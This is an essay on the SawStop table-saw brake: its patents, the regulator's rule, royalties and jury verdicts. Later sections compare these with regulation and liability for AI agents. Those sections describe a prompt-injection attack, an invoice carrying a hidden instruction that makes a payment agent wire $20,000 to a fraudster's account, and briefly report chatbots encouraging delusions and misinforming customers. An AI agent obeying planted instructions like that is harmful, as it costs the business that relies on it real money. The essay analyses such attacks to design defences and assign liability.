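*Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) objected that SawStop had offered one patent and kept more than 100 others. At the February hearing, Howard had claimed to know of no other patents that would hold competitors back, adding, "We are not a gatekeeper." Eleven weeks later, SawStop sued Felder over three of the patents it had kept.

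SawStop's lawsuit is better evidence that its patents could block competitors than the number of patents it owns, because a company can own a hundred patents that competitors easily design around, or one that nobody can avoid. Feldman acknowledged in 2023 that the Commission did not know the status of most of SawStop's patents. But SawStop sued over three of them, so it evidently thought they covered a competitor's product, whatever its chief executive told the Commission.

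The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission objected in September 2025, after the Consumer Product Safety Commission had announced that it would drop the rule. His letter adds little evidence. In *Anticompetitive Regulations Ferguson Letter*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that recent reporting had "revealed" that the sole holder of the patent on finger detection proposed the rule to eliminate competition. He cites a newspaper opinion column for this and presents the letter as his own view, not the agency's. But SawStop's petition had been public since 2003, and SawStop was not the only company with a detection system. The National Consumers League replied that the rule was "technology neutral", according to Adams.

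### How the Commission answered

The Consumer Product Safety Commission made the same point in 2023, and thought that leaving the method open would encourage new designs. Felder had developed its system since the 2017 proposal, and this showed that invention had not stopped. The law normally gives manufacturers at most 180 days to comply, but the Commission proposed 36 months because one supplier dominated the technology and others would need time to invent an alternative or negotiate a licence.

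The Commission also conceded that current suppliers might have considerable market power for a while. Seven of the 23 firms selling table saws were small, and most of those would need a licence, because developing their own system would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and perhaps several million. Small firms that got a licence would pay royalties to a competitor, and those that did not would probably leave the market. The Commission had no legal power to license the patents itself or to control prices.

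Trumka thought the patent problem might not exist. Bosch, Hitachi, Stanley Black & Decker and Techtronic had worked on AIM in a joint venture, which Commission staff believed had produced at least one viable product. Trumka suspected all four companies might already have rights to use it, and wrote to ask them. But if the product was the REAXX, as seems likely, any such rights had not been enough to keep it on sale.

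Trumka's objection that a three-year wait would mean 150,000 more injuries overstates the harm of waiting, because the rule covered only new saws and most of those injuries would have happened on saws people already owned. A shorter deadline would also have strengthened SawStop's bargaining position, since redesigning a saw takes one to three years and a manufacturer in a hurry has to accept whatever terms SawStop offers.

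The Commission correctly said that its rule permitted any method and did not require SawStop's product. But in 2023 SawStop was the only company selling a bench saw with AIM in the United States, and the one rival bench saw had infringed its patents. A maker of cheap saws might still have had to choose between accepting SawStop's terms and leaving the market.

### Why royalties did not count as a cost

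The Commission left royalties out of its estimate of the rule's costs. Economists call a royalty a transfer because it moves money from one party to another without using up resources, and federal guidance tells agencies to keep transfers separate from costs. If Grizzly pays SawStop $20 for permission to use an invention, Grizzly or its customer is $20 poorer and SawStop is $20 richer. Spending $20 on an aluminium block, by contrast, uses metal that somebody had to produce and that society can no longer use for anything else.

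A royalty is a transfer, but it can still do harm by raising the price so that some people go without a saw. Staff appear to have allowed for this. They valued the loss to people priced out of bench saws at $11.02 million, spread over 97,917 lost sales. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, the average person priced out loses half the price increase, so staff must have assumed an increase of about $225. That is $32 more than the $193 they allowed for manufacturing. The gap is also $32 in their high estimate, and it looks like a royalty. For contractor and cabinet saws, the gaps are about $100 and $200.

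At those rates, royalties on all the saws sold under the rule would total $22 million to $31 million a year. With the Commission's arithmetic corrected, the rule's net benefit was at least $1.1 billion. Ordinary royalties therefore would not have changed the result, even if they were counted as a loss to Americans because the money went to a German owner.

The calculation is less reassuring because a mandate would have let SawStop charge far more. Suppose Grizzly makes $70 on an ordinary saw and could make $90 on one with a brake, before any royalty. Without a rule, it would pay SawStop at most $20, since it could sell the ordinary saw instead. With a rule, the ordinary saw is illegal, and Grizzly would pay nearly $90 to stay in business. The extra $70 comes entirely from the rule, since the brake is no better than before. Economists call this patent hold-up.

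### What a promise of fair terms would have changed

The usual remedy is for the patent owner to promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, as companies often do when an industry standard relies on their patents. The owner agrees to license anyone who will pay a reasonable royalty, and a court can set the amount if the two sides cannot agree.

Stanley Black & Decker asked the Commission to demand such a promise from SawStop, including a commitment not to seek bans against companies willing to pay. Had SawStop made it in 2002, Grizzly could have insisted on an offer in 2011 instead of being told to lobby for a rule. Bosch could have kept selling the REAXX while the two companies argued over the price. Buyers could then have chosen between two brands of bench saw, and the Commission might have known the size of the royalty.

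What Gass offered Grizzly in 2011 was weaker. A royalty of $500 per saw is non-discriminatory if everyone pays it.

FRAND terms would not have ended the argument over royalties. At the 8 percent rate discussed with Ryobi, the royalty would be $16 on a saw with a wholesale price of $200 and $160 on one at $2,000, though the brakes are much alike. Stanley Black & Decker wanted the royalty to depend only on the sensing and braking parts. If those cost $74, the higher of two estimates from 2012, 8 percent is about $6 on either saw. SawStop would presumably have asked for a higher percentage. A court can settle a dispute over the rate, but it would have no rate to settle if SawStop refused to license at all.

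The Commission had no power to force SawStop to make the promise. The patent exemption in Minnesota's bill avoids this problem, because an owner who refuses to license on fair terms would lose the customers the law would otherwise force to buy from it.

### Rival systems in 2026

Competition has grown at the expensive end of the market. In 2023, Felder's safety system was available on one model, at more than $25,000. ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* later described it as limited to industrial saws costing $15,000 or more. By February 2026, Felder had extended it to its mid-range K700 and K740 saws, according to a contributor to *I love my SawStop PCS but would love this PCS even more*, a thread on a forum for owners of Festool tools. The contributor prefers Felder's system because it resets immediately and doesn't damage the blade. Altendorf also sells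 a sliding saw with a safety system.

None of this helps someone shopping for a $139 bench saw. Some of SawStop's patents have expired, two of them before the 2023 proposal, but no big toolmaker appears to have released a cheaper saw with AIM since. The REAXX has not returned to the market either.

So far, large brands have not entered the market as SawStop's patents run out, which suggests that the main obstacle is cost, weak demand or fear of lawsuits rather than patents. The evidence is not conclusive, because the broadest patent is still in force and SawStop never had to give it up. The years after 2033 will provide a clearer test. If DeWalt and Milwaukee still sell only ordinary saws a few years after that, it will be hard to argue that SawStop's patents are the main obstacle.

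### Whether AI agents have the same problem

A safety feature blocked by a patent tends to appear in one company's products and hardly anywhere else, as the brake did. Safeguards for AI agents have not followed that pattern. Approval steps are common among competing products, restricted permissions and sandboxing are much older than agents, and signed web requests use an open standard. The Supreme Court also made patents on simple software ideas harder to defend in 2014, ruling in *Alice v. CLS Bank* that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. A patent on the idea of asking someone to confirm a payment would probably fail that test.

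A patent could still cover something more specific, such as a particular way of detecting planted instructions. Before requiring a safeguard, a regulator should search for patents on the methods that would satisfy the rule and ask the patent owners for licensing terms. Without such a search, the claim that patents are holding back agent safety is a guess.

A more likely problem is a rule written around one supplier's product. For example, a regulator might require every agent that can make payments to screen incoming email with a classifier, because the best-known developer does it that way. A competitor that keeps the model that reads email separate from the model that makes payments would then have to add a classifier it may not need. The company that already sells classifiers would gain customers without needing a patent.

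Compliance costs can also favour large firms. An outside security test costs about the same however many customers the product has. If it costs $300,000, a developer with 300,000 customers pays $1 per customer, and one with 200 customers pays $1,500. Most of the cost of a software safeguard comes before the first sale. Small saw makers would have faced a smaller disadvantage, because part of the brake's cost is metal and electronics that every manufacturer buys for each saw. The SBA Office of Advocacy repeated its warning about small saw makers in 2024, and small agent developers could make a similar case.

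Model providers are in the position closest to SawStop's. HubSpot builds its agents on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI also sells its own agents. If a rule required evidence that the underlying model resists planted instructions, HubSpot could not produce all of it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI might supply the test results late, charge for them, or reserve its best protections for ChatGPT Agent. Grizzly had the same difficulty when it needed permission from SawStop, which sold competing saws.

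### Writing a rule that does not pick a winner

A rule for agents could require a result, as the saw rule did. Testers might send an invoice agent 1,000 emails with planted instructions and pass it if no more than a fixed number caused a wrong payment. A developer could meet that standard with a classifier, separate models, a payment limit enforced by the bank, or some combination.

Before the rule becomes final, the regulator should also check whether at least two independent suppliers can meet the requirement at a price ordinary developers can afford. The Commission could point to Felder's system, but that didn't help a company selling cheap bench saws. If only one supplier can meet the requirement, the regulator could delay the rule or get the supplier to make a binding promise of fair terms first. Once the rule is in force, the supplier has little reason to make that promise.

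Each duty should fall on the company able to carry it out. A model provider would have to give product makers the same test results and protections that its own agent team gets, on the same terms. Product makers would be responsible for the permissions and approval steps they build.

Lowering small developers' costs would be better than exempting them, since a small company's agent can send money to a fraudster as easily as a large one's. A regulator could publish a free set of test emails and a program to run them, and give small firms longer to comply. It could also require the costly outside test only for agents that can do serious damage, such as those able to move large sums. An agent that only summarises meetings would not need the test, whoever made it.

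## What jury verdicts did to table saw design

Anyone who loses fingers on a saw without a brake can sue the company that made it. If enough people win, the company will pay more in compensation than brakes would have cost, so it will have a reason to fit them even if no regulator requires it.

Injured woodworkers have been suing manufacturers since 2006 for selling table saws without a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. Some juries have sided with them, and one awarded $1.5 million, but the big brands still sell saws without the brake.

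### A $179 saw and a $1.5 million award

Carlos Osorio repaired and installed hardwood floors for a contractor in Massachusetts. Early in 2005 the contractor bought a Ryobi bench saw from Home Depot for $179. On 19 April Osorio was cutting a board lengthwise when his left hand slipped into the blade. The saw's guard was off, as was its rip fence, the rail that keeps a board straight as it passes the blade. The Verdict (2014), a magazine for defence lawyers, reports that Osorio felt the wood chatter and pushed harder. An editorial in the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, says he had never used a table saw before and had received only brief instructions.

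American workers generally cannot sue their employer over an accident at work, because workers' compensation insurance pays them instead. Osorio sued the saw's maker, Ryobi, for negligence and for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability, a seller's unwritten promise that a product is fit for its ordinary use. He argued that the saw had a design defect, a flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous and its maker liable for the resulting injuries. To show this, his lawyers pointed to a bench saw with SawStop's brake as a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer, workable design that Ryobi should have used. Gass testified that he had presented the brake to Ryobi in 2000 and that it would add "less than $150" to the price of a saw.

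After an eight-day trial in early 2010, the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, which the Sun Journal says was six times what his lawyer had sought. The jury also found him 35 percent at fault, which would have cut the award to $975,000 if negligence had been the only successful claim. Ryobi owed the full amount because the jury had also found a breach of warranty, and his fault did not reduce the damages for that.

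### What the jury could weigh

Ryobi appealed to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, and lost. The opinion, by Judge Torruella (2011), in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, lists five factors that a Massachusetts jury may weigh when it judges a design:

| Factor | Evidence and argument at the trial |
|---|---|
| How serious the danger is | Osorio's own injury, and other evidence about the dangers of the saw |
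| How likely an injury is | Accident statistics, which Ryobi called irrelevant |
| Whether a safer design is mechanically feasible | A dispute over whether so light a saw could absorb the shock of the brake, and testimony that Ryobi and its competitors were developing a detection system themselves |
| What the safer design would cost | Gass's figure of less than $150, which Ryobi challenged |
| What drawbacks it would have for the product and the user | A larger, heavier saw, and false alarms in wet or pressure-treated wood |

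Ryobi argued that Osorio had to present an alternative design that suited this particular saw in weight, cost and other features. Torruella disagreed. A higher price counts against an alternative design, but the jury decides how much, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the benefits exceed the costs.

The Verdict found this alarming and compared it to calling an $18,000 car defective because it lacked a $15,000 safety feature. The proportion is roughly right, but the comparison leaves out how much harm the feature prevents. By the Commission's later estimate of that harm, the feature could be worthwhile even if it nearly doubled the price of a $179 saw.

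Ryobi's most ambitious defence was that Osorio's claim would make every cheap, light table saw legally defective. Courts have generally refused to impose categorical liability, which would make a company pay for injuries from a whole type of product even though no safer version exists. Cigarettes are the classic example. Ryobi also cited a case in which another appeals court refused to require a Volkswagen microbus to protect people in a crash as well as an ordinary car does. Buyers had chosen the van for its low price and carrying space, and could see what they were giving up. In another case, a court allowed a company to sell a bullet-resistant vest that covered less of the body but let the wearer move more freely.

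Torruella answered that a categorical claim lacks an alternative design, whereas Osorio had offered one and the two sides had argued about it for hours. But whether the brake counts as an alternative depends on how the product is described. A saw with a brake is still a table saw that a contractor can carry to a job, but not one that sells for under $200. The court left the jury to decide which description mattered, and another jury could decide differently.

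The trial judge, Gorton, had been even less impressed by the warning that cheap saws would disappear. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, he noted that the model that injured Osorio was already off the market, and he declined to speculate about how the verdict would affect the industry.

### Later cases went both ways

Fine Homebuilding, a magazine for builders, reported that about 60 similar lawsuits had followed. By the time the next case reached a jury, Osorio's lawyers had reportedly filed more than 90, with Gass as an expert witness in every one.

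In the next case, in Illinois, Brandon Stollings sued Ryobi over a 2007 accident in which a kickback pulled his hand into the blade of his Ryobi saw. He lost an index finger and parts of others. The saw's blade cover was joined to two anti-kickback devices, so when Stollings took off the cover, he removed all three. Ryobi's former chief engineer testified that he had also taken the cover off his own saw at home and fitted a riving knife instead, a cheap plate behind the blade that holds the cut open. Stollings argued that Ryobi should have supplied either a riving knife or the brake, at $50 to $150. In August 2012 the jury found for Ryobi.

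A year later, the Seventh Circuit appeals court overturned that verdict and ordered a new trial. Judge Hamilton (2013) objected that Ryobi's lawyer had spent more than half of the opening statement accusing Stollings's lawyers and Gass of a "joint venture" to force companies to license the brake. Ryobi was entitled to tell the jury that Gass had an interest in the result, but the lawyers' motives had no bearing on whether the saw was defective. Pro Remodeler, a trade magazine, reports that Stollings later received $2.5 million, but this figure is less certain than the amount in Osorio's case because it does not come from a court record.

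In 2014 a man in Minnesota who had severed a nerve on a saw asked for $6.4 million and got nothing, according to Johnson & Bell (2014), the law firm that defended Ryobi and two related companies. He blamed his injury on the saw's lack of a more convenient guard, the brake, or both. In *Jury Sides With Techtronic In Woodworker's Saw Injury Suit*, apparently about the same case, Sundar (2014) reported that the jury found the saw's design had not caused the injury. A jury could reach that conclusion without deciding that the design was safe.

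William Anderson's case produced some of the best evidence on the cost of a brake. In 2011 Anderson lost three fingers on a Ryobi bench saw whose guard his brother had removed. According to the order in the Middle District of Florida's *Anderson v. Techtronic Industries North America, Inc*, the company's engineering experts told the jury that a brake would double the saw's weight and raise its price tenfold. The company's internal documents gave much lower figures, indicating that in 2001 the brake would have added less than $100 to the manufacturing cost and brought the retail price to $230.

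In May 2015 the jury found the saw defective but put 75 percent of the blame on Anderson. The court subtracted that share from damages of about $107,800, leaving $26,949.37. Osorio and Anderson had both worked without a guard and both persuaded a jury that the saw was defective, but Osorio's award was more than 55 times as large. The difference came partly from the rules on shared fault and partly from the juries' very different views of what the injuries were worth.

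The First Circuit returned to alternative designs in February 2026, in a case about a larger machine. Luis Prieto operated a laser-cutting system that Cincinnati Incorporated had designed and installed. In 2018 a descending steel beam crushed him in a gap at most a foot wide. An expert for Prieto's estate said the machine should have had an emergency stop within reach of the gap and a pressure-sensitive mat to stop the machine when somebody stood there. The trial judge ended the case before it reached a jury because the expert had agreed that a barrier at one entrance, since removed, was a reasonable safeguard.

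In *Alicea v. Cincinnati Incorporated* (2026), Judge Aframe revived the design claims. Cincinnati had argued that a stop button and a mat would tempt workers to enter the gap, much as saw makers argued that a brake makes woodworkers careless. Aframe cited Osorio's case and replied that a jury should weigh that possibility.

The 2026 opinion is stricter than the earlier one about what an injured person must show. Torruella had suggested that Massachusetts law might allow a jury to find a defect without an alternative design. Aframe wrote that there must be an available change that reduces the risk without undue cost or interference with how the product works. The estate also lost its claims about the missing barrier. Nobody knew how Prieto had entered the gap, so the estate could not show that a barrier at that entrance would probably have kept him out.

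### Why one company's brake might expose the others

Selling a saw with a brake can also increase the claims against a company. Suppose a company has already sold two million ordinary saws and introduces a model with a brake. The new model will injure fewer people, but anyone hurt by an older saw can now point to it as proof that the company knew how to prevent the injury. People hurt by other brands can use it the same way against the companies that made their saws. Each company might therefore prefer that nobody sell the brake.

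In federal court, an injured person generally can't use a company's later safety improvement to prove that its earlier product was defective. But if the company denies that a safer design was feasible, the improvement may be admissible to show that it was. Saw makers usually denied this, and in the Florida case Ryobi complained that the judge had let the jury hear about later changes to its saw.

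Osorio's lawyers alleged at his trial that fear of lawsuits over conventional saws had kept every big toolmaker from adopting the brake. FairWarning, a non-profit news service, brought the claim to a wider audience with an investigation published in Salon as *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013). The Mother Jones version reported that companies publicly objected to the brake's cost and false alarms, but also worried about a wave of such lawsuits. FairWarning relied on court records and testimony, so its report does not independently confirm what people said in court.

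SawStop made a more serious accusation in February 2014, when it sued nearly two dozen saw makers and related companies under antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrict competition. Reinhart, a law firm for the defense, put the claim at $200 million, which a court would have tripled if SawStop had won.

According to SawStop's complaint, the companies held a separate session during the Power Tool Institute's annual meeting in October 2001. They decided that all of them would adopt the brake or none would, and then agreed that none would. As long as no major company sold the brake, each could tell juries that the brake was not a practical design. The complaint says that companies already negotiating licences then found excuses to stop.

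The trial judge dismissed the case in July 2014. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit revived SawStop's boycott claim against several of the companies because the complaint gave a date, a place, the names of participants and a motive. The panel rejected SawStop's separate claims that the companies had corrupted the voluntary safety standard. Judges have to assume at this early stage that the facts in a complaint are true, and Judge Agee, who wrote the opinion, warned that the ruling did not endorse SawStop's case. The US Supreme Court left the ruling in place in *Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc. v. SD3, LLC* (2016).

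SawStop lost two years later because it had sued too late. The law allowed four years, and Agee (2018), in *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated*, held that SawStop had known enough to sue by December 2003 at the latest. Gass had accused the companies of collusion in a newspaper in 2004, and a law firm had warned SawStop in 2006 that time might be a problem.

No court therefore decided whether there was a boycott. The evidence for different parts of the story varies a good deal:

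- The companies' joint venture on AIM was no secret, since the government announced it in 2003. Witnesses in the Florida case testified that the main aim was to avoid paying Gass royalties. Trying to invent a cheaper rival is not the same as agreeing to keep the brake off the market.
- David Peot, a former Ryobi engineer, testified at Osorio's trial about the 2001 meeting. Agee later described this as testimony that the industry had colluded by a secret vote. The judge who dismissed the lawsuit in 2014 had read the same testimony as describing only the plan for a joint venture.
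- SawStop's vice president, David Fanning, recalled a talk to defence lawyers in 2001 by a Black & Decker representative about keeping evidence of SawStop out of court. Fanning took it as a clear call for a boycott, but that was the interpretation of someone with a stake in the dispute.

There is better evidence that the companies feared liability than that they agreed to reject the brake. Peot accepted that companies without the brake "could" have been in "real legal trouble" if a major competitor had adopted it. Each company could have recognized this risk and turned SawStop down without consulting the others. They also had ordinary reasons to hesitate in 2001, since SawStop had not yet tested the brake in the marketplace and itself estimated that fitting it to every table saw could take until 2008.

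The companies argued that fear of liability could not explain what they did after 2004. They said that once SawStop was selling saws with the brake, anyone could show a jury that it worked, so a company worried about lawsuits should have rushed to get a licence. Agee replied that SawStop had less than 1 percent of the market, so the others could still dismiss the brake as a fringe product. That is plausible, although dismissing the brake this way had already failed to persuade Osorio's jury in 2010. Bosch launched its REAXX saw a few years later, so the fear did not stop every company permanently.

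### What a verdict costs per saw

Suppose a company sells 10,000 bench saws. At the Commission's injury rate, they will cause about 559 injuries over ten years. If one of those people wins $1.5 million, as Osorio did, and the rest get nothing, the cost is

$1,500,000 ÷ 10,000 = $150 per saw

That matches the highest amount Gass said the brake would add to the price. The company would break even on the brake if one injured person in 559 won an award of that size. If amputations make up the same share of these injuries as they do on table saws generally, about 51 of the 559 people would lose part of a finger or more, and the company would break even if one of those 51 won.

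An average injury would happen about five years after the sale, and Osorio's verdict came about five years after the accident, so the company would pay about ten years after the sale. Discounted at 3 percent a year, $150 paid then is worth about $112 on the day of the sale. Legal costs would add to the company's expense. In an Illinois case over the same missing brake, *Wielgus v. Ryobi Technologies, Inc. et al*, the two sides filed 41 motions about what the jury could hear, and the judge wrote eight opinions to decide them.

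Injured people appear to win far less often than one time in 559. At the same injury rate, the country's 5.35 million bench saws would cause roughly 300,000 injuries in ten years. To cost the industry $150 per saw, injured people would have to win about 535 awards the size of Osorio's in that time, or more than 50 a year. The cases described above include two wins, or three if Pro Remodeler is right about Stollings. The awards total about $4 million, or 75 cents per saw.

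Some plaintiffs probably settled in private, so 75 cents per saw is too low. But even if all 90 lawsuits filed by Osorio's lawyers had ended in payments of $1.5 million, the total would have been $135 million, or about $25 per saw. Adding $500,000 in legal costs for each case would bring it to about $34. Other lawyers may have filed more cases, but there would have to be several times as many before a company saved money by fitting a $150 brake, and the Commission expected a brake to cost $193 or more.

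### Why the verdicts changed so little

For most injured people, a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble, because most blade injuries are cuts and a design-defect case requires expert testimony from engineers, long arguments over evidence and a trial. Anderson, who lost three fingers, won in court but received less than $27,000. A lawyer paid a share of the award would lose money on many such cases, even if an expert testified for free, as Gass did for Stollings.

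One jury's verdict also does not bind the next, so the jury in Minnesota was free to reach a different result from Osorio's. Osorio's win did not make saws without brakes illegal, and Ryobi could pay him and keep selling them. A company that loses occasionally can treat the awards as a cost of doing business, and insurance may spread that cost more evenly.

Companies could also improve their legal position more cheaply by fitting a better guard. Osorio's lawyers had criticised the saw's guard as well as its lack of a brake, and Gorton noted that the current version of the saw apparently had a better one. Once a saw has a better guard, an injured person can no longer claim that the company should have supplied one. But the verdicts explain little of the change in guards, because UL had already revised its voluntary standard in 2005 and 2007 to require changes to guards and kickback protection,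 before any jury had decided a case about the brake.

The Sun Journal raised a different objection, asking what the other saw makers were supposed to do if Gass had licensed the brake to only one of them. Ryobi could not rely on this objection, because Gass had offered it the brake. But SawStop later refused to license Grizzly. A lawsuit could make ordinary saws more expensive for a company in that position to sell, while the company had no lawful way to add the brake.

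Even a company that could get the brake would face claims over the saws it had already sold. If it put a brake on every new saw, its older saws would go on injuring people for another decade, and the injured people's lawyers would have a better argument than before. The company would pay for every brake from the first day, but the savings would come slowly as new saws replaced old ones.

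## Liability for harm caused by AI agents

The Trump administration is counting on the threat of lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial incentive to build protections before release.

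The saw verdicts were too rare and too small to have that effect. The outcome could be different for agents, because an approval step needs no hardware and costs little to copy. But a court would first have to hold somebody liable, and the wholesaler's invoice agent shows how hard that could be. If the agent has no approval step, a fraudster could email an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes the agent send $20,000 to an account the wholesaler has never paid before.

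### Whom the wholesaler could sue

The fraudster is liable but has vanished. The wholesaler's bank probably owes nothing. American banks generally have to refund businesses for unauthorised transfers, but the agent logged in with credentials the wholesaler had given it, so the bank can probably treat the payment as authorised. The remaining parties who might be liable are the product maker and the model developer.

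The wholesaler has a contract with the product maker and can sue for breach of it. It can also sue either company in tort, the branch of law that covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract. Its options look like this:

| Claim | What the wholesaler has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The product maker broke a promise in the agreement | The agreement probably promises little and caps the damages |
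| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the loss | Courts rarely recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial loss |
| Design defect | The agent is a product, and a reasonable safer design would have prevented the loss | Courts have not settled whether software is a product, and they restrict claims for financial loss here too |
| Strict liability | The agent caused the loss, however careful the company was | Courts mostly reserve this for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting |

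According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only one of the three tort claims that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence claims concern the company's conduct and design-defect claims concern its product, but the two overlap heavily in practice because both depend on whether a sensible precaution was missing.

### Whether the agent is a product

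Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have often treated software as a service. The best-known ruling on AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the chatbot expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists the case among several in which courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products.

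The ruling is a weak precedent because the judge issued it at an early stage, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones. Product liability is also mostly state law, and Ramakrishnan found that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product. Still, the distinction the Florida judge drew would help the wholesaler, because the lack of a pause before a payment is clearly a feature of the software rather than an idea.

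Most of the other suits that Ramakrishnan lists are also about conversations. Families have sued OpenAI over suicides, and one complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a man's delusions before he killed his mother. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the way its Comet agent used Amazon's shopping site, but the dispute was about access, and no customer had lost money. A small Canadian case from 2024 is closer to the wholesaler's problem. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a customer about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay.

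California has since passed a statute barring a similar argument, that defendants are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The product maker could not escape liability there by blaming its agent, but the wholesaler would still have to prove the rest of its case.

### Whether a safer design was available

Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that harmful behaviour by an AI system usually counts as a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. A manufacturer is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked blade on a single saw. But every customer gets the same agent, so a dangerous one is usually dangerous by design, and the injured person has to show that the company could reasonably have made it safer.

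The wholesaler has better evidence on this point than Osorio had when he sued Ryobi. Osorio relied on a single company's brake and had to argue about whether it would fit a light, cheap saw. The wholesaler could show the jury several competing agents that ask for approval before a payment or another sensitive step. The product maker would reply that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an agent. That is a good argument against asking 400 times a day, but a weak one against asking about new bank accounts.

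Judges sometimes put the question of reasonable care as a sum, known as the Learned Hand test after the judge who devised it. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the harm. Confirming 20 new accounts a day takes the wholesaler's clerk about ten minutes, or $100 a month at $30 an hour. Suppose one fraudulent invoice arrives each month, each would cost $20,000 if paid, and the clerk would catch them all. If the agent obeys one planted instruction in 50, the expected loss is $400 a month, and skipping the confirmation was unreasonable. If it obeys one in 500, the expected loss is $40 a month, and a court could reasonably excuse skipping it. The outcome depends on how often the agent obeys planted instructions,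 which the product maker may know from its own tests but the wholesaler almost certainly does not.

The product maker could not escape liability merely by showing that many rivals also omit the safety step. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm, and radios would have brought them weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available device.

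Making the safeguard optional is a better defence. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a bus company had declined an optional alarm that sounds when a bus reverses, and a reversing bus injured one of its drivers. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, because the bus company knew about the alarm, knew how it would use its buses and could weigh the risk itself. An agent maker that offers approval steps as a setting can make the same argument, which gives it a legal reason to leave the choice to customers. The argument is weaker for agents, because the wholesaler knows its own payments well but cannot judge how easily a hidden sentence would fool the model, and may never have found the setting.

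### Whether an approval step would have saved the money

The wholesaler also has to prove that the missing step caused the loss. Courts usually reject the defence that the fraudster caused it when the precaution exists to stop exactly that crime. It is harder to prove that the clerk would have rejected the account. Someone who approves 20 new accounts a day might well have approved this one, particularly if the fraudster had copied a real supplier's invoice. Prieto's estate similarly lost its claim about a missing barrier because nobody could show that the barrier would have kept him out.

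American courts normally ask whether the precaution would more likely than not have prevented the harm. The wholesaler can recover the full $20,000 if tests show that clerks catch 60 percent of such frauds, but nothing if they catch 40 percent.

Herbosch suggests borrowing a different rule from medical malpractice. When a doctor fails to give a treatment that works only some of the time, some courts award the patient the value of the lost chance, which is the harm multiplied by the probability that treatment would have prevented it. The wholesaler would then get $12,000 in the first case and $8,000 in the second. This would also give product makers a better incentive, because under the ordinary rule a company whose missing safeguard would have stopped 40 percent of frauds pays for none of them.

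### Why a strong case could still fail

Even if the wholesaler proved all of this, a court could dismiss its tort claims because it lost only money. Courts readily make a careless company pay for injuries or property damage, but with narrow exceptions they do not make it pay for purely financial loss. One reason is that a single mistake can cost many people money, with no obvious limit. Another is that businesses can agree in their contracts who bears such losses.

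Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole" and gives the example of a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer. Under existing negligence law, no one is liable for that harm, even if the developer was careless. The restriction distinguishes agents from saws more than any other legal rule does. Tort law protects people best against bodily injury, which is the harm saws cause, and least against the kind of loss that agents handling payments and messages mostly cause.

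The wholesaler would have to rely on its contract with the product maker. Software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees, and American courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. If the wholesaler pays $500 a month, it could recover at most $6,000 of its $20,000, and only if the product maker had broken a promise. It would have a stronger claim if it had negotiated a promise that the agent would never pay a new account without approval, but a small wholesaler that clicks "accept" on standard terms has no chance to negotiate.

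### How far the law should change

Scholars disagree about how much of this needs to change. Herbosch thinks existing law is adequate, with some adjustments. *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), his longer article on which the essay draws, argues that agents resemble ordinary products far more than people assume. In his view, the developer is usually best placed to prevent harm, because it chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through the price. But users should be liable for risks they understand, as when a doctor relies only on a chatbot's advice to treat a patient. Besides the rule on lost chances, Herbosch proposes treating bad training data like a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for it. Neither change would let the wholesaler recover its money, because the restriction on financial loss would remain.

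Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has argued for a product liability framework in work focused on medical devices containing AI. In a more recent article, she and Kenneth Abraham propose product liability or strict liability for some harms and negligence for others.

Ramakrishnan objects that product liability generally applies when a company sells or distributes a product, so it would miss harm from a developer's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a model its own developer was running. Ramakrishnan prefers to extend negligence law in two ways. First, courts would recognise a duty to guard against agents that do what would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, or that clearly violate people's expectations of safety. Second, someone who showed that an agent had plainly malfunctioned could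 take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

These proposals would be hard to apply to the fraudulent invoice, because the wholesaler's agent was itself deceived, like a gullible clerk, rather than lying to a customer. The wholesaler would have to persuade a court that businesses legitimately expect a payment agent not to follow instructions in a stranger's email. That expectation seems fair, but a product maker that had warned about planted instructions would dispute it.

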